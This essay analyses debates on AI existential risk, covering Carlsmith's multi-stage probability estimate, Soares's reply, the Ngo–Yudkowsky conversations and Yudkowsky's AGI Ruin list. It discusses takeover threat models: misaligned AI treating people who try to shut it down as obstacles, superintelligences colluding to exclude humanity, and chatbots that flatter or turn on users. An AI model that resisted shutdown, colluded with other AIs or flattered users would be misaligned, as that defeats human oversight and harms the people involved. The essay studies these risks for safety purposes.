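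Carlsmith pointed out that humanity might not need all three of Soares's conditions to survive. There is some chance of surviving even if AI comes within 20 years, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. Requiring all three conditions repeats one of Yudkowsky's three errors, leaving out other routes to an outcome, which in this case is survival. If humanity was safe when all three conditions held and had a 30% chance of surviving otherwise, Soares's illustrative 22.5% chance of survival would rise to 46%.

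Carlsmith also answered the charge that he had left out routes to catastrophe. He didn't think the premises about APS systems, a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power excluded much, because almost any story of disaster involves all three. He could imagine people building dangerous systems without strong incentives, perhaps from scientific curiosity, or mishandling an easy alignment problem. But he didn't think such cases made up close to half of the total risk. If he was right, adding them would less than double his estimate.

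His most useful suggestion was that if a common factor makes all the premises likely to be true together, a good argument should include that factor as a premise. In Trump's case, for example, the forecaster should estimate the probability that Trump is a really effective campaigner, and then the probability that he is nominated if he is one and if he isn't. This keeps the benefits of splitting the question while accounting for the correlation.

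For AI, Carlsmith considered very fast progress and general human incompetence as common factors. But he saw no reason why the true difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. These are separate facts about the world, so a common factor would have to be whose judgment about them is reliable. His best candidate was "Eliezer is right about stuff". If Yudkowsky turns out to be right about the first few premises, people should trust him more on the rest. Carlsmith also proposed an argument with only two premises to estimate, that AGI will arrive by 2070 and that the MIRI writers are right about what follows.

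That argument puts some pressure on his own 5%. Take being right to mean that catastrophe is 95% likely once APS systems are feasible, and keep Carlsmith's 65% for their becoming feasible by 2070. If q is the chance that the MIRI writers are right, the total must be at least

0.65 × q × 0.95.

For this to stay at 5%, q can't be more than about 8%, even if every rival view implies no risk. If the rival views imply a 5% risk, q has to be about 3%. Someone can reasonably think MIRI is 97% likely to be wrong, but that is a definite opinion about MIRI, and a person who assigns six middling probabilities can easily hold it without noticing. With the later estimate of 10%, q can be as high as 16%.

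### How much of the gap comes from the form

Soares also tried the six-premise version, to see whether the longer list would lower his answer. Rounding to the nearest 5%, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, or 69% in total, compared with 77% for three premises. He took this as a sign that he had not fully avoided the fallacy. But about half of the drop came from the premise about the difficulty of alignment, which he put at 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. If he had used the same figure in both, the extra steps would have lowered his total by only about four points.

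Extra steps cost little when the numbers are close to 100%, so Soares's test can't show how they affect somebody with more moderate views. The three-premise figures show more clearly where he and Carlsmith part ways:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total if he took Soares's figure for this premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 35% | 95% | 12% |
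| Misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | 5% | 77% | 77% |

They differ most on the last premise, where failing to condition properly on the earlier premises would also distort the total most. Carlsmith partly conceded this. He had been thinking of raising the fifth premise of his long version because he had underestimated how likely AI is to take over completely in a world where it has done a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that premise from 40% to 60% would bring his total to about 8%, and raising it to 80% would bring the total to about 10%.

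Conditioning can explain only part of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and 77%. The first three of his six premises multiply to 21%, so he would have reached only 21% even if he had treated the later premises as certain. Measured as a ratio, that is about half of the gap, since 21% is roughly four times his estimate and 77% is roughly four times 21%. To reach 77%, he would also have to change his mind about when AI arrives, whether anyone has reason to build agents, or how hard alignment is. As he said, alignment being hard doesn't follow from AI arriving soon.

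Even that half gives the objection too much credit, because it counts the two men's many disagreements about what happens after alignment fails as effects of the argument's form. Soares thinks it would be hard for an AI to do a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone. He expects a system's abilities to jump as the quality of its thinking improves, so that it passes quickly from harmless to unstoppable. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He argued that the coronavirus was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and governments still had not banned the research that makes viruses more dangerous.

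Carlsmith found the coronavirus example fairly convincing, but he pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller accidents at nuclear power plants. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb other countries' computing centers. Soares granted that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would be capable of that much damage and no more. Rules about multiplying probabilities can't settle this disagreement.

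Soares compared the hope that alignment will be easy to a programmer's hope that the code has no bugs. He thought alignment was too hard to solve in the short time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he did not claim that it was harder than any problem humanity has faced. Carlsmith expected researchers to work for years with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. He also gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems "just do what you train them to do".

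Carlsmith explained the gap in much the same way. He was somewhat more hopeful than Soares about many things, including the ease of alignment, the speed of progress and the competence of institutions. He therefore thought many premises that Soares put above 90% had a substantial chance of being false, and these differences compounded. Soares said at the start that the difference between 5% and 77% implied a significant disagreement about AI, and discussed that first. He ended by calling the report remarkably well reasoned and its analysis "a good breed". This verdict is much milder than Yudkowsky's in 2016, when he advised people never to reason in stages.

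However, the premises did not fully show where the two men disagreed. Soares found Carlsmith's definition of APS systems awkward and used his own broader idea of AI systems worth worrying about. He warned that this might have moved some of the disagreement from one premise to another. One reader of the exchange thought the main crux was whether a system trained toward a goal really ends up with that goal, and complained that neither man had given a decisive argument about it. Another replied that this was a mistake, and that it mattered much more whether developers can specify a good goal and whether countries can coordinate.

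Another reviewer worried about the report's framing and thought people should ask how humanity could reach a "win condition" with AI. In strategy board games, this means a position from which a player can be fairly confident of winning. With AI, it might be a position in which aligned systems stop anyone from deploying a dangerous one. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to picture a particular AI and ask whether it would take over, which makes it easy to forget how many companies and governments might build one. If one careless developer is enough for a takeover, some of the premises may deserve very high probabilities that would feel overconfident to a reader picturing one system.

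Carlsmith accepted that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought that estimating the chance of a really good future was too broad, because it would include the misuse of aligned AI, disappointing outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. The reviewer replied that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are best.

Despite these doubts about the framing, the reviewer assigned the same six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%, six times Carlsmith's figure. So using six premises doesn't force a low answer, though the reviewer, like Soares, had the fallacy in mind when choosing the numbers.

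### The 2025 dispute about the report

Carlsmith's report came up again in 2025, in a debate about how to influence AI companies. *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) argued that people who seek modest changes inside these companies learn to think more carefully, because they have to persuade staff who know the technical details. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that moderates tend to believe whatever sounds moderate. His two examples were a report that estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing computers with brains, and Carlsmith's "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate of 5%", which he said had given only an 80% chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

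Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Buck Shlegeris at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that the description of Carlsmith's premise was "false as stated". Carlsmith's 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, which are a narrower category than agentic AI, and people might try to build something even without strong incentives to do so. Shlegeris corrected the date of the other report, which came out in 2020, not 2021. Yudkowsky accepted both corrections and explained that he had been writing on his phone.

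Greenblatt agreed that the report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had thought so at the time. His reason was that AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems, so the second premise isn't needed. Carlsmith had mentioned this possibility himself as one reason for adding a percentage point or two to his total.

The premise Yudkowsky picked out has little effect on Carlsmith's estimate. If Carlsmith had put it at 100%, as Soares did, the estimate would have risen from 5.1% to 6.4%. His estimate is so much lower than MIRI's mainly because of the premises about alignment and what happens when it fails.

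The participants also disagreed about what hindsight can prove. Yudkowsky's comment implied that the error should have been obvious in 2021. One participant objected that calling something obvious after the event adds nothing to a person's earlier predictions. Another replied that mathematicians sometimes find a mistake in a proof only after someone produces a counterexample, even though the mistake was there all along. Hindsight can reveal a mistake in reasoning this way, but assigning an event a low probability is not a mistake in reasoning just because the event later happens.

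Soares put the premise about incentives at 100% in his reply. By 2025 another commenter thought companies were so clearly trying to build APS systems that he offered to bet on it, and he suggested spending of more than $1 billion a year as the test. Greenblatt still put the premise at 90%, and then at perhaps 95%, because some other design might work better by the time anyone can build APS systems in Carlsmith's exact sense. Soares's figure has held up better than Carlsmith's so far, but this premise matters least to their disagreement, and Carlsmith's overall 5% estimate was a forecast for 2070.

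### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates the risk at 2.6%, which is lower than Carlsmith's estimate even though it has no deadline. The main reason is that the blogger is more optimistic about alignment. The blogger's two stages on alignment give a 9% chance that it fails. Carlsmith's probabilities for his third and fourth premises, which cover roughly the same questions, multiply to 26%, and Soares's multiply to 86%. The blogger and Carlsmith are fairly close on what happens once alignment has failed. The probabilities for the blogger's last two stages multiply to 32%, compared with 38% for Carlsmith's last two premises and 95% for Soares's. Replacing the blogger's 9% with Soares's 86%, and changing nothing else, would raise the 2.6% estimate to 25%.

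While writing his reply, which was published by February 2026, Harms checked with the blogger what each stage meant. The 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents covered all of time "till the very distant future" and included the possibility of a worldwide ban. Harms objected to counting a ban as a reason for a low estimate, because MIRI's claim is about what happens *if* somebody builds superintelligence, and a ban is what MIRI hopes for. He is right that the two sides were estimating different things, but removing the first stage only raises the blogger's figure from 2.6% to 2.9%.

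A misunderstanding about the second stage mattered more. The blogger had written that enough RLHF might align AI by default. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Harms argued that it can't produce real alignment, because it teaches a model to give people what they approve of, even when they are wrong. If slaveholders trained a model this way, he argued, it would learn to argue for slavery. A commenter then suggested that by RLHF the blogger had only meant current alignment methods in general. In the LessWrong version of his reply, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms added that he had checked and the commenter was right. He had already admitted that in that case much of his section on the subject might fail. He and the blogger had given numbers or arguments for the same stage while meaning different things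 by it, as Soares and Carlsmith had done with dangerous AI.

Harms thought their main disagreement was about present AI models. The blogger believes that models like Anthropic's Claude are already aligned and that the danger comes from later ones that won't be. Harms believes that no existing model is aligned, and that they seem friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. When he brought up chatbots that had flattered or turned on their users, the blogger conceded that it was more accurate to say of earlier models that "they weren't agentic" than that they were nice. The blogger would look for misalignment by reading a model's private reasoning and giving it chances to misbehave. Harms replied that such tests do find bad behavior, but that he would not believe the models were aligned even if the tests found none. A clean result would therefore support the blogger's 70% for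 ordinary training but do little to change Harms's mind about the stage where they differ most, which would take some other kind of evidence.

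## The 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky over main arguments and predictions

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo began a series of long text conversations about how hard alignment is. Ngo thought the problem could be very hard but was much less sure than Yudkowsky that it would end in disaster. Soares moderated, and other researchers read along and commented. Soares and Carlsmith had agreed on a list of premises to assign probabilities to, but Ngo spent much of this debate trying to find out which premises Yudkowsky's view rested on, and Yudkowsky kept correcting Ngo's answers.

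Ngo hoped that AI would become good enough to do most of the alignment research before it became able to take over. Yudkowsky replied that somebody would have to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thought they would have between three months and two years to do it, even if things went well. He expected any AI capable of such an act to be dangerous already, especially one that could solve alignment.

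### The request not to name a main idea

Ngo summarized both sides, and Yudkowsky corrected the summaries in the margins. In one draft, Ngo wrote that the core concept people have trouble grasping is consequentialism, which in this debate means choosing actions by their predicted results, not the moral theory of that name. Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a" and added that there seemed to be an endless list of such concepts.

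In November 2021, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the transcript asking readers not to summarize it with phrases like "and so Eliezer's MAIN idea is that", and to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". He explained that each person he talks to gets stuck somewhere different, so what he stresses depends on the listener. People used to get stuck on whether superintelligence was possible, but most of those he was arguing with in 2021 accepted that and had other objections. In 2008 he had argued at length with the economist Robin Hanson about AI improving itself, because that was where Hanson disagreed. He told Ngo that he had "just one view of intelligence" behind both arguments, and that he would have explained something else to other opponents.

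Yudkowsky also suspected a less innocent reason for the mistake. Portraying MIRI as obsessed with one odd concept, he thought, lets the other person stop wondering whether they are the one who is stuck. He admitted that believing everyone else was stuck on a minor point could be just as flattering to him. Ngo answered that he had stressed consequentialism because it kept coming up, and asked what role it played if it wasn't central.

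Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, ran into the same objection when he and Yudkowsky discussed the debate that November. Shah's draft summary called one line of reasoning Yudkowsky's "main argument", and Yudkowsky asked him to describe it instead as Yudkowsky's argument in the dialogue with Ngo. Shah agreed but still wanted to know what role the argument played in Yudkowsky's case for doom. It might be one of several fairly independent reasons to expect doom, so refuting it would change almost nothing. It might be the main argument with an emphasis chosen for Ngo, in which case refuting it would matter a lot. Or Yudkowsky might hardly think about it and have ended up discussing it by accident.

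The request is reasonable to make of people reporting a debate, but it doesn't answer Shah. One side may spend a long time defending a claim only because the other side doubts it, so the time spent doesn't show that the claim is its main worry. We can still ask whether that side would reach the same conclusion if the claim were false. Soares told Ngo that Yudkowsky saw the points about consequentialism as obvious background facts, and not as particularly central, but Yudkowsky's conclusion could still depend on them.

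### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo thought that an AI could become far better than people at mathematics, and perhaps at science, without having goals about the world. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. He argued that the two tasks have so much in common that any method that finds a good way to drive red cars will find one that also works for blue cars. An engineer who knew enough could build a system that refuses to drive blue cars, he said, but just leaving blue cars out of the training would not produce one.

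He supports the comparison by arguing that hard problems contain many smaller problems, and that a method that handles all of them is easier to find than a separate trick for each. He concludes that training will tend to find general methods first, and that these will also work on problems nobody trained for. His example is evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for chipping flint and outwitting one another. The resulting abilities also let humans build nuclear power plants.

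Soares explained in his notes why such abilities might be dangerous. A plan that can change the course of history has to keep working when it meets obstacles, much as someone aiming a laser at a distant target has to refocus it in fog and redirect it around mirrors. People who try to shut the AI down are also obstacles. Its makers therefore need a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the makers themselves, which Soares called very unnatural to ask for. Yudkowsky liked the analogy, and he thought it made little difference whether the AI carried out its plans or only wrote them down for people to follow, because the danger comes from how much the plan has to accomplish.

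Yudkowsky concluded that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will predictably overestimate how separate those abilities are. He thought Ngo could correct for this bias without knowing the details. Ngo replied that people who don't know how human abilities work may also make the opposite error, lumping them together simply because humans have them all. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas for sight and hearing, would be too quick to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. So people can't tell from their ignorance alone which way to adjust, and need some evidence about the particular abilities.

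Ngo gave reasons why an AI might be good at mathematics without seeking power, even though humans do both. Humans evolved in dangerous surroundings and in societies that rewarded power. Genes also carry so little knowledge that each child has to learn almost everything from scratch, which favors flexible learners. An AI trained on mathematics faces none of these pressures. Yudkowsky accepted several of these differences. He even said that his model didn't rule out a "shallow" mind that proves a hard theorem by memorizing many small patterns and searching through combinations of them, but he didn't think that proving theorems would save the world.

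Both men used GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as evidence. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many narrow subjects, while Yudkowsky had argued that AI systems would be more general, and GPT-3 was more general than even he had argued. Ngo granted this, but pointed out that GPT-3 could do some reasoning without acting much like an agent, which he took as evidence against a close link between reasoning and agency. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had memorized a huge number of shallow patterns, and he suspected that making such models bigger wouldn't produce true AGI. This answer keeps GPT-3 from counting against his view, but it also limits how much he can learn from GPT-3 about the AI he worries about.

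When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again, Ngo said he thought Yudkowsky was trusting the abstract idea of consequentialism too much, as he had earlier with self-improvement. Yudkowsky had written a great deal about AI improving itself, but researchers then got powerful systems without it, mostly by using more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that the idea was still sound, since he had claimed only that self-improvement would carry AI much further once it was capable enough. He said he had been right about self-improvement but had missed a more boring way for AI to advance. He saw little connection between self-improvement and consequentialism, except that both belonged to a "coherent worldview about cognition".

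That remark makes the worldview sound less like the flooded car, where one fact explained every fault. If the two ideas are only loosely connected, being right or wrong about one is only weak evidence about the other. Yudkowsky did accept part of Ngo's point, saying that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in a similar way.

Ngo then argued that the case for extinction needs an extra premise, that nothing will come along to make consequentialism less relevant. He said another surprise like deep learning would make that premise harder to believe, even if nobody could predict what the surprise would be. Yudkowsky said he had already allowed for this by telling people to prepare for a "miracle", meaning an unexpected development that makes survival possible. He thought it reasonable to expect surprises, but not to expect one that helped in just the way people needed.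 He declined to give a probability of being saved by a miracle, except to say that it was less than 10%.

### The argument over expected utility

Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism is closely related to expected utility theory, which describes an agent that scores each action by the value of its possible results and how likely they are. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o₁*, *o₂* and so on, the score is

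P(*o₁* given *a*) × U(*o₁*) + P(*o₂* given *a*) × U(*o₂*) + …

where U is the value the agent puts on an outcome. A 50% chance of something worth 10 scores 5, so the agent prefers it to a certainty of something worth 4.

Yudkowsky expects powerful minds to come close to this pattern because departing from it wastes resources. Someone who pays five apples for two oranges and later trades the oranges for four apples has lost an apple and gained nothing. No fixed set of values explains both trades, since two oranges would have to be worth at least five apples and also no more than four. Training that penalizes such losses pushes a system toward acting as if it had consistent values. Yudkowsky and Soares worry because nothing in the argument determines what those values will be.

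Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had produced, for example in economics. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo program was much deeper evidence, because creatures that evolved to run around the savanna had also gone to the moon. Ngo said he wanted predictions that somebody had made using the theory and that had come true. Yudkowsky answered that such predictions are rare, because people have already made the same ones from common sense.

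Yudkowsky gave an example from evolutionary psychology, which explains human motives by their usefulness to our ancestors. It predicts that people will enjoy sex. A skeptic will say that everyone knew this already, but organisms could just as easily have wanted to roll down hills, and the theory explains why they don't. Expected utility theory similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and act on both. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for a way around it.

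Ngo accepted that fitting old data is evidence for a theory, but said that any theory can fit old data. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that a theory fits everything only if the person using it derives its predictions incorrectly. Ngo replied that this was the point at issue, since he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions about AI correctly. He said that people have often become attached to a theory that matched the facts they had and overestimated how well those facts supported it. He thought that making predictions which could turn out false was about the only reliable protection against this mistake.

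Each man was right about a different thing. Suppose a theory and its rival start out equally likely. If the theory makes some fact 90% likely and the rival makes it 30% likely, observing the fact raises the theory to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%.

As Yudkowsky said, this calculation is the same whether or not the fact was known before anyone thought of the theory. But the 90% is less reliable if it was estimated afterward, because someone who already knows the fact can easily convince themselves that the theory implied it all along. And if both theories make the fact 99% likely, it doesn't favor either one. Almost every account of the human mind predicts that people want some things more than others, so that observation can't favor Yudkowsky's account much.

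Yudkowsky said that he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but that AGI has "only two major datapoints", natural selection and humans. He argued that people who refuse to reason from these will rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought the lack of data made it worse that nobody had used Yudkowsky's theory to predict anything new about those cases. The two cases also provide less evidence than two independent ones would, because natural selection produced humans. Neither case directly shows what happens when a company trains a neural network.

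Yudkowsky denied ignoring the problem and said he had lowered his confidence to allow for it. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he could say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and that would end the debate. He argued that a person lost in a forest without a map should still work out which way is probably north, but walk with less confidence than someone who has a map. Ngo replied that he didn't think they were as lost as Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory behind that assessment were relevant.

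Later in the same session, Yudkowsky complained that people criticize his theories this way much more readily than other people's. Ngo had brought up an essay in which Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected AI to advance more gradually. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed advance predictions from Christiano too. He was right that the standard should apply to both theories. But if neither meets it, we should be less sure of both, which is a bigger problem for someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain than for someone undecided.

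### Probability theory and Newton's gravity

Ngo said that even very basic theories such as probability had led to successful new predictions, and gave the example of applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could count every useful algorithm based on expected utility as a success for his own theory, which seemed to him too easy a way to win.

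Yudkowsky developed this answer in the comments after publication, in an exchange that Bensinger quoted for Shah and Yudkowsky. He thought that Ngo was holding expected utility to a standard meant for theories like Newton's theory of gravity, which describes the world and which astronomers used to predict that Neptune existed. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, a tool for organizing what we know, so it makes no sense to expect it to predict a planet. In Yudkowsky's view, people should have asked Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his particular equations described, rather than asking him to show that calculus was a powerful piece of mathematics. For AI, the right question would be how we know that a real system will end up close to the abstract pattern.

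Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense, because Yudkowsky had it in his head and Ngo didn't. When Yudkowsky said that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo was in much the same position as if the investor George Soros had told him that something followed from "reflexivity", Soros's theory of how beliefs and markets affect each other. Ngo thought such ideas might be too vague to predict anything outside a few special cases. He would have preferred a full explanation, but Yudkowsky found that very difficult to give. Ngo had therefore asked for impressive predictions, to tell whether the concept was precise or just a suggestive metaphor. He compared the problem to the theory of evolution, which is precise when applied to genes but easy to misuse when people extend it to culture.

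Yudkowsky's distinction is good, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence. The proof that inconsistent trades lose apples is mathematics, and no experiment could refute it. Whether the first very capable AI will be consistent enough to pursue a goal against human resistance is a question about the world, like Newton's question about the planets. Answering Yudkowsky's own version of the right question requires evidence of this kind. He had made an advance prediction in the debate, that an AI trained until it solves many new problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood, but in 2021 nobody had an AI capable enough to test it fully.

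One commenter who sympathized with Yudkowsky proposed a prediction that biologists could test sooner. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, and running both reactions at once would waste energy. The commenter predicted that we can assign each chemical a value so that the cell avoids reactions whose products are worth less than their ingredients. If a cell seems to break this rule, biologists should discover that it is getting some benefit they had overlooked. If they look and find none, that would count seriously against the theory. The example shows that what Ngo asked for was possible. But a successful prediction would only show that evolved cells avoid waste, and Ngo could accept that without expecting a mathematics AI to seek power.

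### Understanding that takes homework

Yudkowsky said he couldn't pass on the idea because people need to do "homework exercises" to see it, and he hadn't worked out which ones. He retold a story from the physicist Richard Feynman, whose students in Brazil could recite that light reflected from "a medium with an index" becomes polarized but didn't realize that this applied to sunlight on water. Similarly, a child who has learned that two apples and one apple make the same total in either order may need to see it again with money. Yudkowsky thought he had an unusual talent for recognizing consequentialism in different places, but even he had needed three examples before he understood it: human intelligence, evolution, and a time-travel story he had written in which events had to happen in whatever way produced a fixed result.

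Yudkowsky said that arguing people out of one mistake at a time did not seem to help. He compared them to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated design until they can no longer follow the objection. He suggested that students practice on a few dozen examples of choices that seem to violate expected utility theory, working out each time how to take money from the person making them. They could also try to design an AI that lets people press its off switch but doesn't try to make them press it, and see why each attempt fails. Yudkowsky said he could often skip such work by noticing which way it would change his mind and changing it immediately. He was disappointed that others didn't do the same.

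Some experts know more than they can explain. A radiologist may be unable to say how she recognizes a tumor, but biopsies show how often she is right. A mathematician may tell a student that only practice will make a theorem seem obvious, but the mathematician can set the exercises and anyone can check the proof. In both cases outsiders can judge the expertise without sharing it. Yudkowsky could offer them less. The result that would settle his forecast is the disaster itself. His exercises show why inconsistent choices leave an agent worse off and why an obedient AI is hard to describe mathematically, but someone could do them all and still doubt that training will produce the kind of agent he expects.

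A critic of the debate used Einstein as an example. Suppose that in 1906 Einstein had announced the conclusions of special relativity, but told anyone who asked for his reasons that they couldn't understand without doing the homework and that he couldn't tell them what the homework was. He would have been right, but his listeners would have had little reason to believe him. In fact, Einstein published his reasoning so that other physicists could look for mistakes.

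In earlier essays, Yudkowsky had used Einstein as an example of someone who grasped deep principles well enough to find the right theory with very little data. Another reader objected that Einstein spent more than a year on a wrong version of general relativity, and returned to the right path partly because his calculations didn't match Mercury's orbit. A defender replied that Einstein's principles had still narrowed an enormous range of possible theories to a few. That seems fair, but the homework isn't enough by itself, since even someone with Einstein's understanding needed observations of Mercury's orbit to rule out a wrong theory among those that remained.

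An outsider should also consider how often people who are wrong say that their critics haven't done the homework. Suppose 90% of people with a real insight that others can't follow would say this, and 60% of people who are mistaken would too. An outsider who was 50% confident that the speaker had a real insight should then become 60% confident after hearing it. Ngo later wrote that Yudkowsky should of course trust his own intuitions, but that people without time to absorb them need some evidence that they are accurate.

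Yudkowsky's record on related questions is some evidence, and in 2021 it was mixed. He did better than Hanson on how general AI systems would be, but he failed to foresee how far they would get without improving themselves. He also said that neither he nor anyone he knew of had predicted in 2014 that AI would beat the best players at the board game Go two years later. An outsider could also check whether people who do the homework come to agree with him, but this test is weaker than it seems because people who already find the view convincing are more likely to finish the homework.

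At least some of the disagreement remained after a critic, Shah, had done much of the reading and understood the argument fairly well. When Shah and Yudkowsky talked, Soares asked Shah to describe the problems that MIRI thought would remain even if one of Shah's favored ideas worked. Shah explained that developers can't train directly on the goal they want, and that even if they could, the AI might learn a different goal that only looks the same during training. Soares called the description "passable", though not complete. Shah said that he usually agreed with each piece of the case when it meant that a *guarantee* of safety would require solving some problem, but he didn't agree that we are almost certainly dead without a solution.

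Yudkowsky thought people like Shah were imagining a world where projects mostly go as planned. He compared AI to rockets, which explode because the forces in them are large compared with the strength of the materials. An engineer's mistakes rarely make a rocket safer, so he thought forecasters should be pessimistic enough that things are as likely to go better than they expect as worse. Soares suggested that Shah's side would answer that many things do work out easily, and that people forget them because they stop being problems. The rocket comparison gives a reason to expect trouble, but how much depends on whether mistakes are as dangerous in AI as in rockets.

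### The cruxes they named

Yudkowsky objected to talk of his main idea, but neither he nor Soares objected to looking for cruxes. In the first conversation, Soares praised the two debaters for "efforts to zero in on cruxes". In the third, he counted among the "key cruxes" whether AI too weak to be frightening could end the period of danger, or whether researchers would at least have a long time to study such systems before more dangerous ones arrived. He also suggested that behind the argument over predictions was a "meta-crux" about which conclusions people may draw from which kinds of observations.

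Yudkowsky also used the word "crux". He said that lots of people are optimistic because they think the world can be saved with less dangerous uses of AI, and called this "a big ol' crux of mine". He gave a more specific example involving AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If designing tiny machines that could carry out a pivotal act took only the kind of thinking used to predict protein shapes, then perhaps people could safely do it with a later version of AlphaFold. He doubted this, but being convinced of it would have changed his mind about something important.

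His complaint about summaries is consistent with this. A shared crux is specific to two people, so if everyone gets stuck in a different place, Yudkowsky may have one crux with Ngo and another with Hanson. That would prevent a critic from finding a single crux of his view that applies to everyone, but it wouldn't make it wrong to look for one. Soares was cautious about naming a crux with Shah, who thought that most of their disagreements came down to how difficult alignment is. Soares said he would be more willing to accept this as the crux if Shah could first state, to Yudkowsky's satisfaction, which other problems Yudkowsky saw and why better tools for looking inside AI systems wouldn't solve them.

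After the third conversation, Ngo understood the outline of Yudkowsky's views better but had not changed his own mind much. He was surprised by how much the disagreement seemed to depend on how quickly AI would become dangerous. Shah looked for an explanation of Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and offered to bet that alignment researchers would not become more pessimistic as they watched their ideas fail. He withdrew the offer when it seemed that by failure Yudkowsky meant a superintelligence killing everyone, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

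Shah then proposed that the crux might be Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the first try. He accepted that if people lose control of a misaligned superintelligence, they won't get another chance. But he mostly rejected the claim that work on weaker, controllable systems would teach them almost nothing about superintelligence. Yudkowsky said that he didn't hold that claim in that form. He compared early failures to those of the researchers who planned in 1955 to make major progress on AI in one summer. They learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but that didn't show them how to build AGI two years later. Shah expected experience with weaker systems to teach people much more than that, as Carlsmith had.

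## The 2022 list of lethalities: a chain, separate dangers or one model?

In June 2022, Yudkowsky set out his whole case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered reasons to expect disaster. He said he had failed several times to write a well-organized version, because readers have different ideas about why humanity might survive and each wants a different point dealt with first. So he gave up and wrote "a poorly organized list of individual rants", which he thought only slightly better than publishing nothing.

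Yudkowsky had given Ngo much the same reason for not naming a main idea. This matters to a critic, because an item that answers someone's reason for hope need not be a premise of the case for doom. Item 34, for example, is for people who hope that humanity could hold its own among twenty competing superintelligences. He expects the twenty to cooperate and leave humanity out. A reader who never had that hope can ignore the item, and refuting it would restore only that hope.

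Yudkowsky takes two ideas for granted: that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it reasons to survive and gain resources. One commenter complained that he therefore mentions only in passing that AI would try to kill us, and never argues for it. His standard for success is low, since he would accept an AI that did something to save the world with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. He says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but they will have to succeed without it on the first try.

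In item 41, he says that being a core alignment researcher takes the ability to write such a list from scratch "without anybody else prompting you", and that reading it and nodding along is not enough. He grants that some of his analysis is sure to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction", and thinks that finding the mistakes takes the same ability. This goes further than the homework he recommended in 2021, which anyone can do, because people who have read the list can no longer show that they would have written it unprompted.

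Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, called it "ridiculously unfair" to blame others for not having written the list, since any overview depends on what its writer finds important. He matched all but a few of the first 36 items to earlier work by himself, Christiano, Ngo and their colleague Scott Garrabrant, and thought the exceptions only answered particular bad plans. Others disputed some of the matches. When Yudkowsky invited him to name difficulties missing from the list, Hubinger gave five, including that nobody can verify a model's safety without access to how it was trained. Yudkowsky encouraged him to keep going, but said that he himself had been trying to list difficulties "more central than those".

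Yudkowsky ranks his reasons, although he had objected when Ngo and Shah ranked them for him. In item 3, he writes that "practically all of the real lethality comes from" people having to get alignment right on the first try that matters.

A graduate student in mathematics gave another explanation for other people's silence. The student had privately written down disagreements with the list, and found eleven of them in a reply that Christiano published the same month. Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept them private, and said that people who think they have solutions should talk. The student's reasons had little to do with the ability to notice the problems. They included the effort of writing a proper post, anger at the list, and fear of looking like a self-impressed newcomer.

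### Which items depend on which

In the first nine items, Yudkowsky argues that somebody will have to run a dangerous AI safely, and in items 10 to 36 he argues that nobody knows how. The last seven are about the people working on the problem, and he thinks most of them are making no real progress. Five items show how the first two parts fit together.

| Item | Yudkowsky's claim | What it depends on |
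| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The world can't just decide not to build AGI. | Chips being everywhere and knowledge spreading |
| 5 | Building only weak, safe AI won't save us. | Item 4, because otherwise nobody would build the stronger AI |
| 6 | Somebody has to use an aligned AI for a pivotal act. | Items 4 and 5, for the same reason |
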